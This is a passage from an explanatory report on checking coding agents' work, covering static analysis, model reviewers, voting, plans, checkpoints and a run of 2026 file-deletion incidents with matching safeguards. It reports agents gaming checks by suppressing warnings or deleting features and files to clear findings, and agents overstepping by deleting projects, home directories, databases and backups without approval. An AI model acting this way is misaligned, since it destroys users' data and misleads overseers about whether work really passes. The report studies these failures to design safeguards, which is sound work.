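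Studies of smaller tasks show the same gap between code that compiles and code that works. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 16 models 699 short tasks in C. Up to four rounds of compiler feedback raised the share of programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. The programs' similarity to reference solutions hardly changed, however, and the researchers did not test whether the programs worked. In *PROBE* (2026), which did test this, compiler feedback raised the share of programs that passed by about five percentage points on average.

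The value of a detailed error message may depend on how well the model knows the language. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) reports that models repaired 94% of deliberately broken Java programs with the compiler's messages and 92% with simpler feedback, effectively a tie. Most of those programs had syntax errors, which a model that knows Java can find by itself. But *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026) found that in a specialised language for mathematical models, giving only the line number of an error had almost no effect, while a full explanation helped considerably.

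It is also unclear whether agents do better in languages with built-in type checking. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found that, in one company's code, repairs made up 41.7% of commits in TypeScript, which has type checking, and 48.4% in Python. With a second model, the figures were 63.3% and 86.8%. But agents in *APEX-SWE* (2026) solved 27.3% of Python tasks and 12.1% of TypeScript tasks. The work differed between the languages in both studies, so neither isolates the effect of type checking.

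### Rules that only the project knows

Static analysis can help more when it supplies information that the agent doesn't have. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on printing messages from certain code or a requirement that every new command have a test. Claude Code worked on each change five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that showed where each violation was and what the repair should achieve.

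In the next table, a change counts as repaired only if every planted defect was gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there. The costs are averages per change and include the checker's usage.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Cost alone | Cost with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
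| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

Sonnet with the findings repaired twice as many changes as Fable alone, at about a fifth of the cost. When the defect was visible in the code itself, such as a call to a renamed function by its old name, each model repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs without the findings. When a change broke rules about the project's structure or required tests, each model repaired it in 5 to 19 of 45 runs alone and in 35 to 45 with the findings. The counts for these rules include repairs that might not compile.

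The setup of the comparison favors the checker. Wynter works for the company that makes it and had configured it with each project's rules, including the kinds of rules that the planted defects broke. Agents with the checker were told to fix its findings and could have a second session, while the others were told in general terms to review the change. None of the agents could compile code or run tests.

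Without custom rules, however, static analysis tools found few of the defects in the experiment. Nine free tools with standard settings, including Semgrep, Pylint and the Rust compiler, together detected only 8 of the 31. Several of them accept custom rules, but someone has to write those. The dashboard's developer had an agent write the import rules because the tool's settings were hard to learn.

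### Wrong patches with no warnings

When Gemini followed the misleading hint in the scikit-learn issue, it replaced one number with another, and a type checker would accept either as a threshold. Claude's partial fix to Astropy was also valid code, and the loading code it left unrepaired had no type error.

A type checker might have caught one of the errors described earlier, in which agents supplied a value as text when the hidden tests required a number, but only if the project had declared the value as a number. If the agent writes that declaration itself, it can make the same mistake there.

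Security scanners also miss most vulnerabilities in some kinds of code. Lunghi and colleagues had three models write short Python programs, then ran security tests on the programs. In one set of tasks, 62% to 87% of the working programs were insecure, but Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure ones. Pattern rules can't detect a missing permission check, for example, because there is no suspicious line to match.

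The researchers also tried using Semgrep's warnings to guide the models. After each line, a harness ran the scanner. If the scanner found a problem, the harness removed the line and added the warning to the prompt. On tasks chosen because scanners often flag their solutions, this raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working, secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%, with 1.7 times as much output. Asking the model to criticise its own work, without a scanner, achieved 63.5% but took 18.3 times as much output. The two older Qwen models did not benefit from the warnings, often because they broke the program while trying to remove the flagged code.

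Fewer warnings did not reliably mean safer programs. Across three models and four ways of using the scanners, the share of working programs with no warnings rose clearly in all 12 comparisons. The share that were working and secure, as judged by a separate language model, rose clearly in only two. A team that measures an agent's progress by counting warnings could see a large improvement when security has improved little or not at all. These experiments used single programs rather than agents working in a project. Two human experts agreed on only 66% of a sample of the security judgements.

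### False alarms, floods and silenced warnings

People tend to ignore false alarms, but a model may damage working code to clear one. Some tasks in the same study required a web server to accept connections from other machines, a setting that Semgrep flags as risky. The models had instructions to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which typically made the server unreachable. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such warnings before they reach the model.

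Too many warnings can also distract an agent from its task. Each time the dashboard's developer switched on a new set of rules, the tools reported more problems, some important and others irrelevant. Limits on the length of files and functions led the agent to split the code into smaller and smaller pieces, which had to pass long lists of values to one another. To avoid flooding the agent, the harness in *openJiuwen* (2026) ranks the warnings after an edit, removes duplicates and limits how many it shows, both per file and in total.

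An agent can also make a warning disappear without fixing its cause. In Python and TypeScript, declaring a value's type as "any" switches off most type checking for it, and most linters ignore a line with a special comment. The agents in Wynter's experiment often deleted the new file that contained the defect, along with the feature it was supposed to add. CodeAssure normally reports such deletions. When that report was switched off, agents removed the feature in 65 of 375 runs, compared with 9 when it was on. The report covers only deleted or emptied files, so it missed runs where an agent kept the file but deleted the data check that broke the rule.

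Agents may also treat a list of warnings as complete. One change added a required argument to a function, but four calls left it out, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only the reported call. Without the checker, it had fixed all four calls every time. Telling the agent to look for related problems beyond the reported ones might prevent this, though Wynter did not test it.

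Some warnings are wrong, so agents should be allowed to suppress them. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) has an agent decide whether a warning is justified, then either fix the code or suppress the warning. The agent is instructed to prefer suppressing the warning on a single line, because suppressing warnings for a whole class can also hide problems in code added later.

The dashboard's developer rewrote the linter's messages to tell the agent when an exception is acceptable. For a value of type "any", the agent may declare a proper type or suppress the warning with a comment that gives a reason. For limits such as function length, it may raise the limit slightly instead of turning the rule off, so the warning returns if the code gets much worse.

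The developer found these exceptions a good place to start a code review. The agent often raised the limit on function complexity, although it suggested good ways to simplify the code when asked. This was the only limit where the developer had forgotten to include a message telling the agent that exceptions should be rare.

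## Do plans, second opinions, repeated attempts and checkpoints catch wrong choices?

All of these checks catch some errors, but none is reliable when it depends on the same misreading as the patch. Plans mostly change how long an agent works, and repeated attempts help mainly with random errors. Recent models used as reviewers catch about half of the wrong patches that pass a benchmark's tests.

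### Plans

An explicit plan can help an agent keep track of a long task. Fan and colleagues built a harness that required the agent to write a plan before doing anything else, let it update the plan later, and added the current plan to the prompt at every turn. They ran four models with and without this feature on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Solved without a plan | Solved with a plan | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
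|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron 3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Only the smallest model's gain is too large to attribute to chance. That model ended 68.6% of its runs without editing a file when it had no plan, compared with 27.8% when it had one. With a plan, the success rate among runs that edited a file fell from about 43% to 35%, probably because the model attempted harder tasks it would otherwise have abandoned. The gain therefore seems to come from the model making more attempts rather than better choices.

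Planning cut costs by about 30% for the two strongest models, mostly by reducing repeated checking after the fix. The study covers 176 combinations of model, benchmark and settings, but only eight pairs compare planning with no planning, and each combination ran only once per task.

Stating a diagnosis before editing doesn't seem to help much either. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested telling agents to describe the bug and their planned fix before their first edit, with five runs on each of 50 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's resolve rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%.

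A plan can also contain the same misreading as the patch. A person reading the plan might notice the mistake, but neither study tested that.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the project's files partway through a run. Kim and colleagues found five runs in which the agent produced an exact copy of the reference patch and later spoiled it. All five copies passed the hidden tests, so checkpoints could have rescued those runs.

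That doesn't show that checkpoints improve an agent's results in general. The researchers identified the edit to restore by comparing the agents' edits with the reference patch, which doesn't exist for an unsolved bug. An exact copy of the reference patch was also bound to pass.

Another 25 runs contained an edit close to the reference patch, but those edits couldn't be rebuilt reliably enough to test. Even if checkpoints rescued all 30 runs, that would be only about 2% of the 1,607 failed runs in this part of the study.

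In real work, the harness needs another way to decide which edit to save. Kim and colleagues suggest saving an edit once it passes the tests. The project's existing tests aren't enough, because they usually pass before the repair too. A reproduction test written by the agent may be wrong. Running tests after every edit could also multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

A rule based on visible tests can also save the wrong version, as happened with the fake compiler in *SpecBench*.

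Stopping an agent when its own tests first pass can also prevent a correct fix. Goel and colleagues looked at 3,031 successful runs in which the agent kept editing after that point. In 2,948 of them (97.3%), the earlier version already passed the benchmark's tests. In the other 83, it didn't, so blocking further edits would have made the run fail. The analysis excludes failed runs, so it can't show how many of those an early stop would have saved.

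A harness can avoid this loss by letting the agent continue and keeping the saved version as a fallback. It has to choose between patches at the end, as it does when an agent makes several attempts.

### Repeated attempts and voting

A harness can run an agent several times and submit the most common answer. Suppose a bug has only two possible patches, one right and one wrong, and each run has a 70% chance of producing the right one. If the runs are independent, the majority of three runs will be right 78% of the time.

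Now suppose the issue's wording is misleading and each run has only a 30% chance of being right. The majority of three runs will be right 22% of the time, and the majority of five only 16%. Voting favors the most common answer, so extra runs make the misreading more likely to win. *EGSS* (2026) calls this a consensus error.

*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) measured how often such errors recur when models plan multi-step workflows, a different task from code repair. With one small model, voting over a new set of runs produced the same wrong answer in 24 of 25 cases.

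Voting can't help if every run is wrong. On 19 of the 50 tasks in Mehta's experiment, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed. Mehta attributes this to GPT-5 making the same misreading repeatedly, because the wrong patches for each task were much more alike than patches for different tasks. This is weak evidence, since any two patches for the same bug are likely to change similar code.

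Comparing models gives better evidence of a shared difficulty. GPT-5 submitted five wrong patches on 19 tasks, and Llama 4 Maverick did the same on 17 of them. If the two models' failures had been unrelated, they would have overlapped on about 12 or 13 tasks.

Separate attempts at the same program can share errors, whether people or AI agents write them. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by different combinations of agent, model and programming language. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 if their errors had been independent.

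Many of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues then tested every possible group of three programs, taking the majority answer for each input. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this drop probably comes from one program with 10,469 failures. It accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two programs in its group would usually outvote it.

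About 68% of groups never failed, and the rest failed on an average of about 416 inputs, with a maximum of 419. This pattern suggests that voting removed the unusual errors but not the common one, because most of the failing groups contained at least two programs with the same mistake.

Combining attempts from different systems is more promising. According to *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026), the best single system in one collection solved 396 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, but 443 were solved by at least one system. The difficulty is choosing the right patch without the hidden tests. The paper's method assembles a patch from small edits that recur across the attempts. It solved 426 tasks and did better than voting on whole patches or asking a model to choose one.

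Agreement can also guide an agent while it works. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5 which files several other models had opened, and saw a gain of 3.0 percentage points. The p-value was 0.08, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time.

An experiment this small would miss a real gain of this size about half the time, so its result is inconclusive. It also tested agreement about where to look, not about which patch is right. Requiring five of the six other models to agree, instead of three, would have raised the share of correct hints from 52% to 76%, but the researchers didn't rerun GPT-5 with that rule.

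### Checking for unneeded changes

An agent may fix the bug and also make unrequested changes to the code. Goel and colleagues measured this in 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. If the patch still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded. In tests on other inputs, 89% of these blocks changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error, so a reviewer can't assume they are harmless.

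An unneeded block isn't necessarily a mistake, because the tests don't cover everything a project needs. By the same measure, about 14% of the blocks in the developers' own patches were unneeded. A second measure also counted a block as needed if it had the same effect as part of the developers' patch. Agents scored 4.5 percentage points lower than the developers on that measure, but it favors the developers.

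Patch size is a poor warning sign. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but only 1.09 times as many when test files are excluded. A limit on changed lines would therefore mostly discourage agents from writing tests.

Goel and colleagues tried two ways to remove unneeded code. In a self-audit, the model had to justify every block and drop any it couldn't justify. In test-based pruning, software undid each block and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed.

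| | Self-audit | Test-based pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded blocks found | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Removed blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Patches that still worked | 98.2% | 89.1% |

Pruning found nearly twice as much unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and it broke about one patch in nine. Most of its mistakes involved behaviour that neither set of tests covered. It could be used on only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, because the other runs had no suitable tests to repeat. Showing the suspicious blocks to a reviewer would be safer than deleting them automatically.

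All of these patches had already passed the benchmark's tests, so the results don't show whether either method would catch a wrong fix. Neither method checks for missing changes, such as the one the sports club's sign-up form needs.

### Review by another model

A reviewing model reads the issue and the patch, and may run the code, before accepting or rejecting the change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers on 90 patches for Django. All the patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but stronger tests and a further check of every label indicated that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. The researchers varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

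| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | $0.01 |

Reviewers did better with more effort, but even the best one accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. For Opus, medium effort was almost as good as high effort and cost about 20% less. The smaller models gained more from going from medium to high effort.

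Suppose that 1,000 patches pass a project's tests and 167 of them are wrong, roughly the share that the stronger tests find for Django. Opus at high effort would reject 91 of the wrong patches and 48 of the correct ones. Of the patches it accepted, 91% would be correct, compared with 83% without review. About a third of its rejections would be mistakes, so an agent shouldn't rewrite a patch just because a reviewer rejected it.

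The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, another model judged that the issue didn't require the behaviour the stronger test checked. Without those patches, the sample is too small to show clearly that effort helps.

Opus had also memorized many of the official fixes during training. Given only the issue, it reproduced 67% of the fixes' changed lines that weren't in the issue text. It accepted 71% of wrong patches when its review relied on a memorized fix, and 46% otherwise. Differences between the patches could explain the gap, but memorizing a fix evidently didn't guarantee a good review.

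Reviewing is harder when nobody has reported the bug yet. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 past changes, each of which had introduced a bug that someone later reported. The best systems found about a third of those bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would greatly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

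More evidence doesn't always make a reviewer more accurate. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), unchecked structured evidence led reviewers to reject more bad patches but also more good ones. With official test results, five of six reviewers rejected more bad patches and fewer good ones, and two judged all 122 patches correctly. However, those results nearly reveal the answer, because test runs also determined which patches counted as correct. The experiment shows that models can use reliable evidence, but an agent working on a new bug still has to produce that evidence.

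Asking the same model again may add little. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time. Other judges were much less consistent in *WitnessGym* (2026), where two models assessed each of 1,400 patches three times and a judge's verdicts on the same patch matched only about 60% of the time.

Many reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to challenge the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

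### Review by people

A project's maintainers know things that aren't in the issue, such as how users rely on a feature. In METR's study, maintainers accepted almost none of the patches that failed the tests, but they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

Those results aren't directly comparable with Claude's, because the patches in the Claude study had passed the benchmark's tests and were probably harder to judge. A fair comparison would give people and models the same patches and count both the errors each group missed and the correct patches it rejected.

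Expert reviewers also disagree with one another. Pereira and colleagues had three developers classify 60 comments written by an AI reviewer. Agreement between any two developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 means complete agreement.

Human attention is also limited. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per proposed change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. A model can help by pointing out possible bugs for a person to investigate, which Pereira and colleagues recommend over letting a model decide which changes enter a project.

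*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. It accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of error it tends to make, and proposes requiring several independent reviewers to agree. How well that works depends on how independent the reviewers are.

### Why independence matters

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of wrong patches. If their misses are independent, the second check will miss 20% of the wrong patches that the first missed, so 4% of wrong patches will get past both (0.20 × 0.20).

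Now suppose that 15% of wrong patches escape both checks for a shared reason, such as an ambiguous sentence in the issue. Each check still misses 20% overall, so it must miss another 5 percentage points among the remaining 85% of wrong patches. That is a miss rate of about 5.9% within this group (5 ÷ 85). If these other misses are independent, the share that escapes both checks is:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² ≈ 0.153, or 15.3%

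Out of 1,000 wrong patches, about 153 would get past both checks instead of 40. A third check with the same weakness would reduce the 153 only to about 150, whereas a third independent check would reduce the 40 to 8.

The 15% is only an illustration, but real reviewers do share weaknesses. In the extra tests by Shen and colleagues, all three Claude models accepted the same two wrong patches at every effort level. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three model judges tended to miss errors on the issues that agents found hardest. They were 38 to 48 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong patch when no other agent had solved the issue than when all the others had.

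More checks also produce more false alarms. If two reviewers each independently reject 6% of correct patches, and a patch needs approval from both, the pair will reject about 12% of them. The total will be lower if the reviewers tend to reject the same correct patches.

Another model that reads only the issue and the patch may misread the request the same way the first did. The most useful second check uses information that wasn't available to the first, such as the correct birth years that the sports club's secretary can supply.

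## What limits the damage when an agent acts on the wrong files?

Tests and reviewers have time to stop a wrong patch because it does no harm until someone accepts it, but a deletion takes effect as soon as the agent runs the command. The useful safeguards therefore limit what the agent can reach, stop a command before it runs, or keep another copy of the files.

### Four incidents from 2026

In September, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, but the agent made a mistake when rebuilding a test copy of the project. According to the fullest account, Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (in Russian), the agent found that the existing script couldn't update the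 copy in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The new script also deleted 48,218 files from the live project in 103 seconds.

The old copy contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk. Suppose the sports club keeps a test copy of its program, and the `lists` folder in that copy is a junction to the real `lists` folder. The membership list then appears in both the test copy and the live program, but there is only one file. Deleting the junction removes only the link, but opening it and deleting what is inside destroys the club's only list.

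The agent's script followed the junctions and deleted files in the folders they pointed to, but left the junctions themselves in place. The command looked safe because every path started with the name of the old test copy, and the agent wrongly treated everything under that name as part of the copy. The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, but only 7,332 of those files were in the old copy.

The script also damaged the `.git` folder, where Git keeps a project's history. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere, and SC Media UK reports that the file history was unrecoverable. The agent didn't tell the developer it had broken something until the script had finished. The whole account comes from the developer's Reddit post, which had disappeared by the time TechRadar published *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed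 how many files were lost.

The second incident came in August, when a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent treated the backup as misplaced and tried to remove it. It ran `rm -rf /c/Users/harih/`, which deleted the user's entire profile folder without asking for confirmation.

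The agent was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where the folder `C:\Users\harih` appears as `/c/Users/harih/`. Tom's Hardware and Rocky (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 backup glitched and straight-up deleted users’ folders!*, suggest that this unusual path made the agent mistake the profile for a temporary folder. That fits the command, but it is their interpretation of a user's post and screenshots. The user wrote that the whole drive was gone, but Rocky points out that the command would have removed documents, pictures, browser data and source code and left Windows itself intact. The `rm` command bypasses the Recycle Bin, and Rocky doesn't mention any recovery.

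Later in August, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. Guillemot explains in *Bad news* (2026) that agents had been filling `/tmp/`, a folder for temporary files, with gigabytes of data. Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a tool that would give each agent its own temporary space and clear it afterwards. The agent started an unrequested review of its design, which triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice. The work passed first to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.

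Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside `/tmp/` could make the clean-up delete files elsewhere, the same problem the options developer ran into a month later. It wrote a "safe" delete script meant to block deletions outside `/tmp/`. To prove that the script worked, the agent told it to delete the home directory, and the script did. The agent's mistake was relying on an untested safeguard to protect the home directory.

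Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the lost data included a week's work. It attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", which usually means two parts of a program use the same name for different values. It also suggests that switching to an older model may have contributed, though nothing shows that Fable would have run a safer test. Many of the files were on GitHub, and Codex pieced others together from disk fragments, session logs and spare copies of projects. The one folder the script failed to delete was `/tmp/`. This account, too, comes from the person affected.

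In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old class notes. The agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) adds that Baude found the files missing when he came back from lunch. By then, Claude had admitted the mistake, listed the deleted files and asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox, an online storage service. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox.

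The evidence is Baude's account and a screenshot of Claude's message. Neither report explains which command deleted the files or why, so we don't know what the agent wrongly believed. The request gave the agent no reason to delete anything.

### How often does this happen?

These incidents show what damage an agent can do, but not how often it happens. In July, Willison (2026), a software blogger, quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, by yurukusa, covers reports filed between 25 April and 8 May 2026. Neither source gives the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong, which is needed to calculate a rate.

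Reports are also a skewed sample, because a safeguard that deletes a home directory becomes news, while a person who loses a few files may never mention it. All four incidents involve Claude, but without usage figures for each agent, that doesn't show that Claude is more dangerous than its competitors.

A user's own good experience isn't much reassurance. An agent that destroys files in three of every 1,000 sessions still has about a 5% chance (0.997^1,000) of getting through 1,000 sessions without destroying any.

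### Which safeguards fit which incident?

The table shows where each safeguard would probably have helped, assuming it covered scripts as well as the agent's own file tools. These are judgements based on the published accounts, not test results.

| Safeguard | Options project | User profile | Home directory | Law notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse paths that lead outside the folder for the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
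| Read a file before changing it | Impractical | Impractical | Impractical | Perhaps |
| Work in a disposable copy | Only if it has no links to the original | No | Yes | Yes |
| Move files to a bin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preview the files and ask for approval | Only if it shows real locations | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Keep a backup out of the agent's reach | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |

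### Checking where a path leads

A path guard compares the location of a file with the area that the agent may change. It has to resolve the path first, which means following every link to find where the file really is. Fan and colleagues' harness does this, so its ban on paths outside the project folder also covers paths that lead out through a link. In Python, a guard for cleaning up the sports club's test copy could look like this:

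```python
from pathlib import Path

old_copy = Path("test-copy").resolve()

def may_delete(name):
    return Path(name).resolve().is_relative_to(old_copy)
```

The function returns `False` for `test-copy/lists/members.csv` because the junction leads to the live program. Without the two calls to `resolve`, it would compare only the text of the paths and allow the deletion.

The guard's boundary also has to be in the right place. The options developer had asked the agent to repair the live project, so the agent presumably had permission to change files there, and a rule against leaving the project might have allowed all 48,218 deletions. Restricting the agent to the old test copy would have stopped them. In the backup case, the agent needed to read the user's profile but only had to write to the backup destination. Baude's files seem to have been in the same folder as the notes the agent had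 to update, so a boundary around that folder would not have protected them.

A path can also change after the agent writes it and before the computer uses it. Gizmochina (2026) reports that a user asked Codex for a script to remove some temporary Python folders. The script quoted the path in a way that one Windows shell accepts and another doesn't. The path became a single backslash, which means the top of the current drive, and the script deleted the contents of the user's F: drive. Sottiaux describes a similar error, in which GPT-5.6 tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that stores the home directory's location, to a temporary folder and then deleted the real home directory. A guard that scans the agent's script can miss both errors, because the dangerous path appears only when the script runs.

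The operating system is a better place to enforce the limit, since commands have to go through it to open any file. A sandbox does this by giving the agent's commands access to only certain folders. Claude Code has one built in, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux inside Windows.

### Reading first and working in a copy

Fan and colleagues' harness blocks an agent from changing files it hasn't read. It also stores a fingerprint of each file's contents to detect whether a person or another program has changed the file since the agent read it. These checks prevent the agent from overwriting work it has never seen, a common risk when an agent picks a file by its name.

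Making an agent read files first is less useful against mass deletion, because it can't sensibly read 7,332 old files before deleting them. The check is also part of the harness's file tools, so it doesn't apply when the agent has only a shell, and at least three of the four incidents involved a shell command or a script. The check might have helped with Baude's notes, but an agent checking page references could easily have read the syllabus before deleting it.

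If an agent works in a disposable copy of the files, the user can review its changes, including deletions, before deciding which to apply to the originals. If Claude had worked on a copy of Baude's folder, Baude would have seen a list of missing files, and the original syllabus would have been undamaged.

The copy has to be separate from the original, though. The options developer's agent was clearing out a test copy, but the links connected that copy to the live project. Rocky recommends containers or virtual machines, which run the agent in an isolated environment and show it only the folders the user chooses. If the user chooses the folder with the only copy of the project, the agent can still delete that copy.

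A lighter version is a Git worktree, a second working folder attached to the same history. *claude code ate my repo* recommends one for each session so that agents don't interfere with one another. Because worktrees share their history, they don't protect it from deletion. *claude code ate my repo* also describes adding a check that blocks an automatic commit if it would delete more than ten files and deletions outnumber additions. The check keeps a mass deletion out of the project's latest saved version, but it can't stop a command from deleting files on the disk.

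### Moving files to a bin

Rocky also suggests giving the agent a trash folder and a rule that it may move files there but never delete them. This would have made all four incidents easy to reverse. It also protects files linked through junctions, because moving a folder within the same disk changes only the folder's address and leaves the linked files where they are. Whoever empties the trash folder later still needs a tool that removes junctions without following them.

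Guillemot wanted to free space, and moving files to a bin doesn't do that until someone empties it. Emptying the bin automatically after a week would still leave time to notice that a home directory is missing.

An agent may ignore an instruction not to delete files. A harness can enforce the rule by replacing the delete command in the agent's shell with one that moves files, or by refusing to run `rm`. But a script can delete files without using `rm`, so these measures work best inside a sandbox.

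Recovery software is a poor substitute for moving files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes an agent's script that deleted files for four minutes. Recovery programs could still list the files' names, but the solid-state drive had already erased their contents. Guillemot was luckier, partly because many of the files also existed elsewhere.

### Previews and approvals

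A preview lists what a command would delete without deleting it. For the options project, a plain list would have had 55,550 lines, all showing paths apparently inside the test copy. A short summary of the files' real locations would have been far more useful, because it would have shown 7,332 files in the test copy and 48,218 in the live project. For Baude, one line naming the current syllabus would have been enough.

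The harness can then ask a person to approve the command. The danger is approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless requests stop reading them carefully. The evidence for this in coding agents consists mostly of individual accounts. One example is a command that wiped a user's home directory:

```bash
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The command's first three targets are project folders, and the last is the home directory. Walker, a developer, admits that the first half of the command looks fine at a glance and that a similar mistake in a longer script would be easy to miss. Docker, which sells isolated environments for agents, traces the case to a December 2025 Reddit post and says the user had asked the agent to clean up an old project.

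Some users turn the protection off because it gets in their way. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports giving Codex full access to the computer because it couldn't create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts. About 240 GB of files then disappeared. Sottiaux says OpenAI's cases most often involved full access, no sandbox and no automatic review. This doesn't show how much those settings raise the risk, because he doesn't say how many people use them safely.

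Other users never turn the protection on. *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C* describes a user who hadn't put delete commands on the agent's list of forbidden actions, and who asks why anyone would think to do so when the task involves no deletion. Safeguards that are on by default avoid this problem.

Users should find it easier to take each approval request seriously if the agent asks less often. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 10,000 would destroy something important. The user will approve harmless requests for about 200 working days before the dangerous one arrives. If one request in 100 is for an irreversible action, and the harness asks only about those, the user will see one request every two days, and one in 100 of them will be dangerous.

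Fan and colleagues' harness sorts every action into allow, ask or deny. A team could use it to allow edits in a disposable copy, ask before any permanent deletion, and always deny the deletion of a home directory or a whole drive. An approval request still delays the work if nobody is there to answer it. Baude would have come back from lunch to an unfinished task, but that would have been much less serious than a missing syllabus.

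### Backups that the agent can't change

Git usually lets a developer undo a bad change, but it stores its history in an ordinary folder inside the project. The script that destroyed the options project's files went through that folder too. Git also can't restore work that the user hasn't committed, and all three reports that yurukusa collected involved uncommitted work.

A Git command can also destroy a project's history without deleting its folder. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, a command that rewrote the history also permanently removed the old commits. The author rebuilt most of the files from Claude Code's session logs, which record what the agent read and wrote, but this first recovery didn't restore the Git history.

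Storing a backup on another company's servers isn't enough if the agent can delete it there. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by a company founder writing as lifeof_jer, describes such a case. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it by sending one request to the hosting provider. The founder says it took nine seconds.

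Backups also need to keep old versions, because a service that only mirrors a folder will copy deletions as well as edits. Baude could get the notes back because Dropbox keeps deleted files for a limited time. For a software project, the equivalent is a remote copy where the agent can add commits but can't remove old ones. Session logs should have similar protection, since they helped rebuild lost files in two of these cases.
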